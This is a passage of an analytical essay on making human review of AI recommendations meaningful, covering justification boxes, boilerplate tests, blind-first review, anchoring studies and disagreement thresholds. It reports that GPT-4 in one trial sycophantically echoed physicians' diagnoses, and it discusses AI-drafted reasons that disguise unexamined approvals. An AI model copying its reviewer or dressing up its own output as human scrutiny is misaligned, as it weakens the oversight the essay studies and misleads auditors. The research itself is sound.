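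Evidence from Illinois is somewhat encouraging. After the state abolished cash bail and required written findings for detention, the median hearing grew from 4 minutes to 16 in some places, and judges explained their decisions in more detail. One study that Smith cites attributes part of the extra time to judges wanting an adequate record for appeal. But the reform changed so much else that the effect of requiring written findings can't be isolated.

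Under a much older rule in federal sentencing, a judge who goes outside the range in the national guidelines must give specific written reasons. According to Smith, some appeals courts reject sentences when the judge's reasoning is unclear, while others uphold sentences when the judge states a conclusion without supporting it. Judges under the same statute therefore face very different pressure to give real reasons. The legal analyses he draws on don't count how often judges use stock reasons, so they are evidence of how courts enforce the rule, but not of how common boilerplate is.

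### When a language model writes the reason

Smith's ban on stock language depends on specific reasons taking effort to write. A language model with access to the file can write one in seconds, citing the right payslip and figure. In the earlier cost model, the paperwork for agreeing would then take only a few seconds again, even if the form requires facts from the case.

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers have an AI write their reasons for accepting its recommendations. The nearest evidence is that doctors already use models for similar writing. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that 15% of uses in the hospital pilot involved drafting sections of clinical notes from the chart and the doctor's shorthand. Staff left no feedback on any of those drafts. People who write notes this way would probably fill in a justification box the same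 way.

If the model that made the recommendation also drafts the reason, an auditor reads the AI's argument under a person's name. Any mistake the model made about the file would probably appear in both the recommendation and the reason, so the two would seem to confirm each other. An AI-drafted reason is arguably worse than "CCCC" because it looks like scrutiny.

A ban on AI-drafted reasons would be hard to enforce. An organisation could ask reviewers about information the model doesn't have, such as what an applicant said on the phone, but many reviews involve only documents the model was given. It could also question a few reviewers about AI recommendations they recently accepted, without letting them consult the file or the AI. A reviewer who had read the case should remember something about it, at least on the same day.

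A reviewer who lets a model draft their reasons may still have examined the case properly. They might dictate "payslips fine, rent figure odd but explained in letter" and have the model tidy the sentence. The finished text may look identical to text the model wrote alone, so an organisation that allows drafting should keep the reviewer's original words.

### Who benefits from a reason?

Writing a reason can help other people even if it does nothing for the reviewer. Doctors' comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" led the Boston team to correct a rule that asked for drug-level tests even when patients only used the drug in their eyes. These comments helped only because somebody eventually read them, and before the study, a student had come across such complaints by chance. Aaron and colleagues say their organisation now emails every comment to the responsible team each day.

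Override reasons are often of no use to their intended reader. Wright and colleagues point out that some reasons defer to another person who can't see what was written. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) say in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that prescribers' reasons are frequently ambiguous to the pharmacists who review orders.

A specific reason, even a false one, gives the person affected something to dispute. If a court writes that a defendant has no job, she can bring her employment contract to the next hearing. The trial judge in the Alabama case argued that the tick boxes gave defence lawyers no idea what to challenge. A benefits claimant would have the same problem if her refusal said only that an officer agreed with the system. An AI-written reason might serve her quite well if it stated the real grounds for the decision, even though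 it wouldn't show whether the officer had thought about her case.

### How to test for boilerplate

The simplest test measures how similar the reasons are. After removing names and reference numbers, an auditor can count the distinct words that appear in both of two reasons and divide by the distinct words that appear in either. "Payslips match declared income" and "payslips match stated income" share three of five words and score 0.6. High scores across unlike cases suggest boilerplate, but 200 applicants may all have payslips that match. The test would also miss boilerplate that a model rewords for each case.

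Boilerplate is a reason that could be attached to any case, so an auditor can test for it by giving a colleague one reason and five case files and asking which file the reason belongs to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. If colleagues do no better than that, the reasons contain nothing specific to their cases. The test also treats short comments fairly, since "potassium was 4.3" would be easy to match to its file.

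Activity logs can show whether a reviewer did the checks their reason implies. If a reviewer accepts the AI's recommendation by citing a payslip nobody opened, they probably didn't check it, unless the screen displayed the figure elsewhere. Total time is weaker evidence because people leave files open during breaks, but spending six seconds on a 30-page file suggests the reviewer didn't read it.

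Auditors can also check the content, as the Harvard team did. They can compare a stated fact with the file. To check a promise, they need a deadline, and the team allowed three days for a test on one drug and twelve weeks for another. Researchers who only want to learn what users dislike often discard the worst entries first. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), which had a language model summarise 3,919 comments, first removed blanks, single characters and entries such as "n/a" and "ok". An auditor of human review should count such entries before deleting them.

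None of this shows that decisions with good reasons are more often correct. An organisation could test this by taking a random sample of acceptances, having people who don't know the outcomes score the reasons, and having others check which acceptances were wrong. If 10% of acceptances with stock reasons and 5% of those with specific reasons were wrong, the organisation would need about 430 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Easy cases could produce the same pattern, because they are easier to explain and to get right. Giving several reviewers the same cases, some with planted errors, avoids that problem.

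Even if thin reasons predict errors, that wouldn't prove that writing reasons makes reviewers careful, because careful people may just write better ones. Auditors could still use the finding to recheck acceptances with thin reasons first. If thin reasons don't predict errors, auditors would find as many mistakes by checking a random sample, without having to read the reasons to choose it.

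## Does judging the case before seeing the AI's answer help?

A written reason comes after the reviewer has seen the AI's recommendation, so nobody reading it can tell whether the reason led to the decision or the reviewer thought of it afterwards. Blind-first review collects evidence earlier. In full, it has five steps:

1. The reviewer examines the case without the recommendation and records a judgment.
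2. The software locks that judgment so that nobody can edit it.
3. The AI's answer appears.
4. The reviewer compares the two answers and makes a final decision.
5. The software logs the final decision beside the first one.

The log of first judgments can reveal deference that the agreement rate alone doesn't show. Suppose reviewers' final decisions match the AI's in 95 of 100 cases, as Spanish police officers' did. If their first judgments matched in 94 cases, they hardly deferred at all, but if they matched in only 70, reviewers switched to the AI's answer in at least 25. Without the lock, a reviewer could edit the first answer after seeing the AI's, and the log would wrongly record their agreement as independent.

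Psychologists study how people take advice using much the same sequence, which they call the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants predicted something about a person from a profile, read an AI's prediction and explanation, and then predicted again, rating their confidence both times.

The form for the first judgment should let reviewers say they are unsure, because their doubt is worth recording and may well disappear once they see the AI's answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people with no money at stake withheld judgment 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with AI advice.

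### Anchoring

The main argument for hiding the AI's answer is that seeing it first can anchor the reviewer. Anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is people's tendency to keep their judgments close to the first information they see, even when it is wrong or irrelevant. It can affect reviewers who check the case themselves. A loan officer who sees the AI's estimate of a 55% risk of default and then reads the whole file may still give an estimate closer to 55% than if they had read the file first.

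A recorded first judgment lets researchers measure the pull when the answer is a number. The weight of advice is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the officer first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 55% and settles on 34%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 14/35, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is independent. In a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with an AI, the average weight was about 0.54. Some movement towards the AI is therefore sensible, and a log full of changed answers doesn't prove over-reliance.

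The ratio is also unreliable when the first answer is close to the advice, because a tiny revision can then count as complete adoption. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) calculated the ratio only when the two differed by at least five units. It estimated the weight on a personal AI's forecasts at 0.41 using the ratio and 0.55 using a statistical model of how people combined those forecasts with their own.

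Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's predictions on the screen. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong AI advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. The AI's prediction influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Some of the overturned estimates may have had little to do with the AI, since two estimates made weeks apart would differ anyway.

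### The experiment with meals

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known experiment on making people think before they follow an AI. It analysed responses from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

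Participants worked under one or two of six conditions. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three were cognitive forcing functions. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it, in which case they could then update their answer.

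Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs for their main comparison. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong:

| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

Over-reliance fell by a quarter, but people using the forcing designs were still much worse at these questions than people with no AI. On the stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

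Across all meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). Since the designs helped when the AI was wrong, people must have done slightly worse with them when it was right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the other designs, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. On average, they didn't like either kind significantly more than the other, but they tended to do worse on the AI's errors with systems they liked and trusted more. An organisation that chose the review screen its staff preferred could end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

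The benefit may also depend on the reviewer. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On the stricter measure, the forcing designs raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. The rise among people low in it, from 3% to 6%, was not statistically significant. But when only the choice of ingredient counted, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. This weakens the evidence that forcing designs mainly help people who already enjoy thinking.

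### Veterinary radiologists

Experts may behave differently from people paid a few dollars to look at meals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, and could then see the AI's assessments and revise.

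The AI gave each finding a probability and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start identified 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% among those who answered before seeing it. This gap only just met the researchers' lenient standard for significance, but a second comparison supports it. It compared findings rated just above 60% with those just below, which had nearly the same probability but no triangle.

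| AI's probability | Saw the AI from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | Identified 20% | Identified 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | Identified 48% | Identified 40% |

The triangle influenced radiologists much more if they saw it from the start. But when a finding was critical for the animal's health, answering first hardly changed how often they agreed with a flag (67% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may put more effort into diagnoses that matter more.

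Answering first reduced agreement with the AI whether or not it was right. On findings where experts usually agree, so that the correct answer is most certain, radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). These rates give a d′, a rough measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, of about 2.0 for those who answered first and 2.1 for the others. By this measure, answering first led radiologists to follow less advice without making them better at judging it. The same calculation for the choice of ingredient in Buçinca and colleagues' study gives about 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, so people there became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

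After seeing the AI's answers, the radiologists who had answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. They revised about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Yet the published accuracy and agreement rates imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements, judged by the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. Answering first seems to have made the radiologists anchor on their own answers instead of the AI's.

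Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer also felt less need to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. When they identified a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. For critical findings, the rates were 9% and 22%. When the radiologist and the AI both identified a finding, the pattern reversed, with those who answered first wanting a second opinion 3% of the time and the others 1%. These are small numbers from few people, some of whom never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that committing to an answer can make reviewers more confident in it without making it more accurate.

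Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image. Those who judged the images before seeing the AI's answer called the AI useful for 17% of them, compared with 36% in the other group, although the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers who rarely change their minds may reasonably wonder why they have to look at the AI's answer.

Earlier experiments with lay people found little benefit from recording a prediction before seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen that found marginal gains in accuracy, and one of their own on algorithmic risk assessments that detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance.

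### Doctors and GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test with a language model. Seventy American physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

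The researchers randomly assigned whole sessions of up to five people to one of two procedures. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use the AI from the start. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians completed the case with ordinary reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and then kept or revised their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both.

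| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians, AI second | 82% |
| Physicians, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point gap between the two procedures could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could have missed a smaller but still useful difference in either direction.

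The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). If this holds up, it counts against blind-first review, because these are the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. But it was one of several secondary results, and it came from a simpler test than the main analysis, which had allowed for differences between physicians and between cases. The two groups' scores for supporting and opposing evidence did not differ.

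The study had no separate group working without AI. The 75% is the AI-second group's average score before seeing the AI, so the rise to 82% includes any benefit from taking a second look. The physicians' scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI and fell in 12. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians were willing to revise their answers. Some of the difference may come from the task, since adding a diagnosis to a list is easier than admitting that a finding isn't on an X-ray.

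The trial provides little evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers planted no errors and didn't report how physicians responded to right and wrong advice separately. Because the AI scored 12 points higher than physicians working without it, a procedure that increases its influence will tend to raise the average score, even if physicians also accept more of its mistakes. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Ignoring a stronger model's advice would probably hurt accuracy more, but the trial can't show whether physicians would ignore it more or less often.

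Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians in that group who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant, on cases that took about 11 minutes. Both groups had to write full answers, so the increase would be much larger in an organisation whose reviewers currently glance at a recommendation and click.

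### The AI has to be blind too

In the AI-second group, the model received the physician's answers together with the case. It was told to finish its own analysis before considering them, but they evidently influenced that analysis. In a sample of 29 of these cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was 3% when they compared physicians' diagnoses with lists from the AI-first group, where the model hadn't seen a physician's answers. For next steps, the rates were 52% and 24%.

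The researchers ran this comparison only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and it covers just two of the six cases. But a gap between 14 in 29 and 1 in 29 is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user.

Agreement is much less informative when the AI copies the reviewer. Suppose reviewers are right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree in 74% of cases, and fewer than 3% of those shared answers are wrong. Now suppose the AI repeats the reviewer's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. They agree in 87% of cases, but about 13% of the shared answers are wrong, and the AI challenges only half as many of the reviewer's mistakes. The log would still look better to an auditor who didn't know the correct answers, because it would show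 more agreement.

This flaw also makes it unclear whether physicians in the AI-second group gained less because they answered first or because the AI then gave them a less independent opinion.

*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* tests the problem more directly by giving language models medical questions along with an expert's opinion that may be wrong. It finds that the prompt's wording influences whether the models correct the expert. But wording is a weak safeguard, as Everett and colleagues' instructions had already asked for independence. Having the AI analyse the case before it receives the reviewer's answer, then storing the result and showing it only after the reviewer has finished, would be safer. A second AI session could then compare the two. A conventional credit-scoring model doesn't have this problem unless somebody includes the officer's opinion in its data.

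### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides far more data on independent judgment, although it concerns human colleagues rather than AI. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests, and other readers settle any disagreement. At some centres, the software hides the first reader's decision from the second and displays the word "Entered" instead.

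*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't, across 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6% of the time if they couldn't see that decision and 33.0% if they could. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, seeing the decision made almost no difference. Flags likewise influenced the veterinary radiologists much more than the absence of flags did.

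In England, a second reader who goes along with a mistaken recall also prevents the disagreement that would have brought in another reader. Hiding the first reader's decision from the second was associated with slightly fewer recalls (39.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 41.6 when it was visible) and no clear difference in cancers found (8.8 per 1,000, compared with 8.6). Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the decision was hidden and 20.6% when it was visible.

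Blinding probably explains only part of this difference. First readers also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers always decide before the second reader does, so the centres must have differed in other ways. But recalls were also lower with blinding at the six centres that used both practices.

Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of double reading in which 83% of cancers were found when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision, compared with 76% without blinding. Blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The study had no one to settle disagreements between readers, and the value of an independent judgment depends partly on how the organisation handles them.

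In Scottish breast screening, second readers can choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 examinations by 11 readers at one service. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. The researchers couldn't tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion. They found no link between agreement and the rate of cancers detected, but with so few readers they couldn't rule one out.

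They warn that seeing an AI's opinion will probably influence readers too, and cite a study in which wrong AI suggestions swayed radiologists at every level of experience, especially the inexperienced. If junior reviewers treat an AI like a senior colleague, they have the most to gain from answering first, though their first answers may also be the most in need of correction.

### Evidence before suspects

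Forensic examiners can anchor on a suspect's sample when they compare it with a trace from a crime scene. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A computer search had put his print on a list of candidates. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had started to see details in the crime-scene print that Mayfield's print had suggested to them. The FBI then changed its procedure so that examiners document the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's.

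In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a similar rule for DNA evidence, called sequential unmasking. The examiner interprets the DNA from the crime scene, which may be damaged or mixed, and records that interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise, the examiner might dismiss a feature as noise because the suspect doesn't have it.

This rule locks the examiner's reading of the evidence as well as the conclusion. An organisation could do the same with AI review. A benefits officer might record the income shown on the payslips, the rent and any missing documents before seeing the recommendation. If the officer then changed the income figure to match the AI's, the log would record the change. If the officer had first recorded only "approve", the log would show a change only if the decision itself changed, so it would show nothing if the AI also said "approve". The forensic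 rule doesn't show how much this would improve AI review, but it targets a mistake that ordinary blind-first review can miss.

### Withholding the verdict

Some designs never reveal which answer the AI prefers. The Judicial protocol, from researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca, gives the reviewer two explanations, each supporting a different answer, and has the reviewer decide between them. The reviewer sees no recommendation to accept or override, so agreeing with the AI can't be the easy choice.

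Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested this approach with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who looked for fractures in 18 difficult spine X-rays. The clinicians first recorded a diagnosis alone. They then saw two maps highlighting parts of the image, one supporting a fracture and one opposing it, and could change their answer. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) reports that overall accuracy was no worse than without the AI. Accuracy improved significantly among the experienced clinicians but not among the less experienced, perhaps because weighing two explanations was too demanding. Fifty-seven percent of responses about the protocol's usefulness were positive.

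These results don't show that the protocol reduces over-reliance. Nobody in the study received only one recommendation, and nobody took a second look without the maps, so the improvement might have come from looking twice. Fregosi also explains that the protocol's justifications are meant to persuade and aren't necessarily factual. At least one of the two justifications must support a wrong answer, and a less experienced reviewer could find that one more convincing.

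*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a larger study that was still collecting data. Clinicians and medical students choose between two diagnoses in ten cases. In five, an AI recommends one diagnosis and explains why. In the other five, participants see arguments for both diagnoses, either from one system or from two rival systems. Everyone does the single-recommendation cases first, so practice could explain part of any difference between the two formats. The researchers will also ask whether participants feel the decisions are their own.

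Fregosi expects people to be more accurate with the single recommendation. That seems likely, because the AI in the study is right in 80% of those cases, so a participant who always accepts its recommendation will score 80%. Someone who sees two opposed arguments has to weigh them very well to match that. Withholding the verdict makes more sense when the AI is not much better than the reviewer, or when the organisation needs a person to take real responsibility for the decision.

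### Reasoning backwards

*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) argues that answering first doesn't fix the later steps. The reviewer and the AI still analyse the case separately. When the AI's answer appears, the reviewer is already anchored to their own prediction and has to work backwards from the AI's answer to guess how it might be right. Holmberg and colleagues would rather have AI help during the analysis, for example by asking questions or setting out evidence for and against several hypotheses.

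Their argument is conceptual and wasn't tested in an experiment, but it fits the behaviour of the veterinary radiologists, who often spent little time on the AI's assessments after recording their own. It fits Everett and colleagues' trial less well, because the physicians there revised many of their answers after the AI compared its analysis with theirs and criticised each diagnosis. Reasoning backwards may be less of a problem if the software explains the disagreement instead of only reporting it.

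*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) supports this idea. In an experiment with 628 people, the AI explained why its choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. Compared with explaining only the AI's choice, this improved people's ability to make later decisions on their own, without making their decisions less accurate. Blind-first software wouldn't have to predict the reviewer's choice, since it would already have recorded it. The explanation could then address, for example, a payslip the officer misread or a symptom the doctor gave too much weight.

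A better explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study of family doctors and lay people, which found that adding explanations to an AI's recommendation may do more harm than good in some situations. Links to the relevant pages of the file are probably safer than a fluent argument, because the reviewer can check those pages.

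### Placeholder judgments

Reviewers can complete a blind-first review without judging the case, just as they can paste in a boilerplate justification. A reviewer who can freely change the first answer could enter "approve" for every case, wait for the AI's answer and copy it. If the AI often disagreed, the log would show frequent changes, which might look like open-mindedness. If the AI also approved most cases, the log would show frequent agreement that appeared independent.

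A form can accidentally make it easier for reviewers to skip the initial judgment. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, every finding started out marked as absent, with a probability of 0%, and about three-quarters of the probabilities stayed there. Most of the findings really were absent, so we can't tell whether a radiologist judged a finding absent or never touched the box. A form with no preselected answer would at least require a choice.

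Reviewers may also know the AI's answer before the software reveals it. The Home Office's IPIC tool selects the cases that caseworkers see, so a case's presence in the queue already suggests that the tool recommends action. Hiding the recommendation would achieve little unless the queue also contained cases the tool hadn't selected.

An organisation could discourage placeholder judgments by withholding the AI's answer in a random 5% of cases, without telling reviewers in advance which ones. The reviewer's first judgment would be the only one on record in those cases, and a supervisor could compare it with a colleague's independent review before the decision took effect. The supervisor would soon notice a reviewer who entered "approve" every time. The same cases would show how accurate reviewers are without the AI, which the organisation needs to know to decide whether their disagreements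 with the AI are useful.

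## Can friction be reserved for the cases that need it?

Blind-first review and rules that make reviewers explain every decision add work to every case, and most of that work goes into cases where the AI was right. An organisation could instead require an extra step, such as a written reason or a second reviewer, only when a mistake is more likely, for example when the reviewer and the AI disagree or another system warns that the AI may be wrong. These checks may miss cases where the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, so the organisation could also recheck a random sample of agreements.

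### Acting on a gap

When the answer is a number, a deviation threshold triggers the extra step if

|reviewer's answer − AI's answer| > t

where t is the largest gap the organisation will let pass. When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, the simplest rule acts on any mismatch. If the categories have an order, the rule can let neighbouring ones pass, so that "low" against "medium" triggers nothing but "low" against "high" does.

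A fixed gap can be a poor guide to which disagreements matter. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and brings in a colleague when the officer's estimate and the AI's differ by more than 15 points. If the officer estimates 4% and the AI estimates 16%, the estimates lead to opposite decisions, but no colleague is brought in. If the estimates are 60% and 90%, a colleague has to look at an applicant who would be refused either way. This lender would do better to bring in a colleague whenever the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 10%.

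All these rules require the reviewer to record an answer before seeing the AI's. If the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, there is no difference to detect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions, supposedly from an AI, cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 80% to 20%. Comparing their ratings with the suggestions would probably have exposed few of those errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise found that people's errors were more similar to a model's when they had AI assistance.

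ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a deviation threshold to check its essay markers. It describes software called e-rater, much older than today's language models, that scores each essay in the background. If the software's score is close to the human marker's, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person marks the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). PowerScore, a test-preparation company, puts the threshold at half a point on a scale from 0 to 6.

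GRE markers don't see e-rater's score, so they can't copy it to avoid a second reading. By contrast, NaviHealth staff could meet their 1% target for deviation from predicted lengths of stay by matching the prediction. The GRE design also limits the damage from bad software, because e-rater's score never enters the average. When Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased the software in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, the main drawback was that 5% to 8% more essays needed another marker.

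German breast screening offers a much larger example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use software with a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and asked the radiologist to reconsider. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used this software, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them, about one in 117. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

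Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net cases, compared with 30 seconds on cases the AI had left unclassified. An extra minute or so on under 1% of cases seems a small amount of extra work for one cancer per 11 alerts. However, the study wasn't randomised, and the software tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal before anyone read them, so the radiologists' first judgments were only partly blind.

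### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

A deviation threshold works well when the reviewer and the AI make different mistakes. In an illustrative set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is wrong on 80 and the reviewer, judging first, is wrong on 150. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 12 cases (15% of 80). The table compares this with a scenario in which both are wrong on 40.

| | Independent errors | 40 shared errors |
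|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is wrong | 68 | 40 |
| Only the reviewer is wrong | 138 | 110 |
| They disagree | 206 | 150 |
| They agree and are both wrong | 12 | 40 |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, the rule sends 206 cases for an extra step, including 68 of the AI's 80 errors. At five minutes a case, that takes about 17 hours, compared with 83 for a written reason on every case, though the reviewer still has to judge all 1,000 cases first. If the reviewer and the AI share 40 errors, the rule can expose only half of the AI's mistakes. A manager would see only 150 disagreements and might conclude that the system was working better.

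When there are more than two possible answers, a mismatch rule catches cases where the reviewer and the AI choose different wrong answers, but it still misses cases where they choose the same wrong answer.

Shared errors can be common in practice. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared an AI's readings of mammograms with radiologists' original readings for 454 women who had developed cancer in the other breast. The AI missed 183 of the cancers and the radiologists missed 211. Both missed the same 145, compared with about 85 expected if their misses had been independent. Comparing their answers would therefore have exposed only 38 of the AI's 183 misses. Some of these cancers may not have been visible on any mammogram, in which case examining the image more closely would not have helped. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved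 artificial intelligence tool* found that the AI it tested correctly located only three of another 18 cancers that screening had missed.

### Settling the disagreement

After a disagreement exposes an error, someone still has to correct it. In the example with independent errors, the AI is right in 138 of the 206 disagreements. Including the 12 errors shared with the AI, a reviewer who always keeps their first answer makes 150 errors, and one who always switches to the AI's answer makes 80. A second reviewer who settles 85% of disagreements correctly would get about 31 wrong, for a total of about 43. If 40 errors were shared instead of 12, the total would be about 63.

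In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI, using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres, with more than three years of follow-up. Pairs of readers then arbitrated. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. Total reading time would still have fallen by 36%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly reports 60% more arbitration readings but 32% less reading time overall.

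The arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that the AI had recommended for women without cancer. But they also overruled it for 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. In 80 of those cases, the cancer came to light only through later symptoms or at the next screening round, so the AI might have caught it years earlier. The arbitrators had some reason to doubt the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location. A deviation threshold would therefore correct at most the 68 exposed errors in the worked example.

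### A prompt at the moment of disagreement

A prompt on the screen costs far less than a second reviewer. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested one with 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses differed, the software asked whether the physician wanted to revise; if they matched, the physician went straight to the next case.

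In Liu and Wu's protocol, whenever a participant in one group made a diagnosis that differed from the AI's, they saw a prompt to actively verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision. Another group read that they alone were responsible for every diagnosis, and a third read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI. The control group read nothing about responsibility.

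| What physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Verify and take responsibility, when they disagreed with the AI | 72% |
| They had full responsibility | 60% |
| Nothing about responsibility | 59% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI | 50% |

Physicians given the prompt were correct 12.5 percentage points more often than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240. The groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the difference arose after physicians saw the AI's answer. Telling physicians that they had full responsibility had no detectable effect, perhaps because doctors, like airline pilots, already see themselves as responsible.

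It's less clear that the prompt made anyone check more carefully. Physicians who saw it revised their diagnoses more often than the control group did, but so did those who were told that responsibility was shared, and that group had the lowest accuracy. A revision can come from a fresh look at the case or from deference to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists sometimes changed their assessments because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves.

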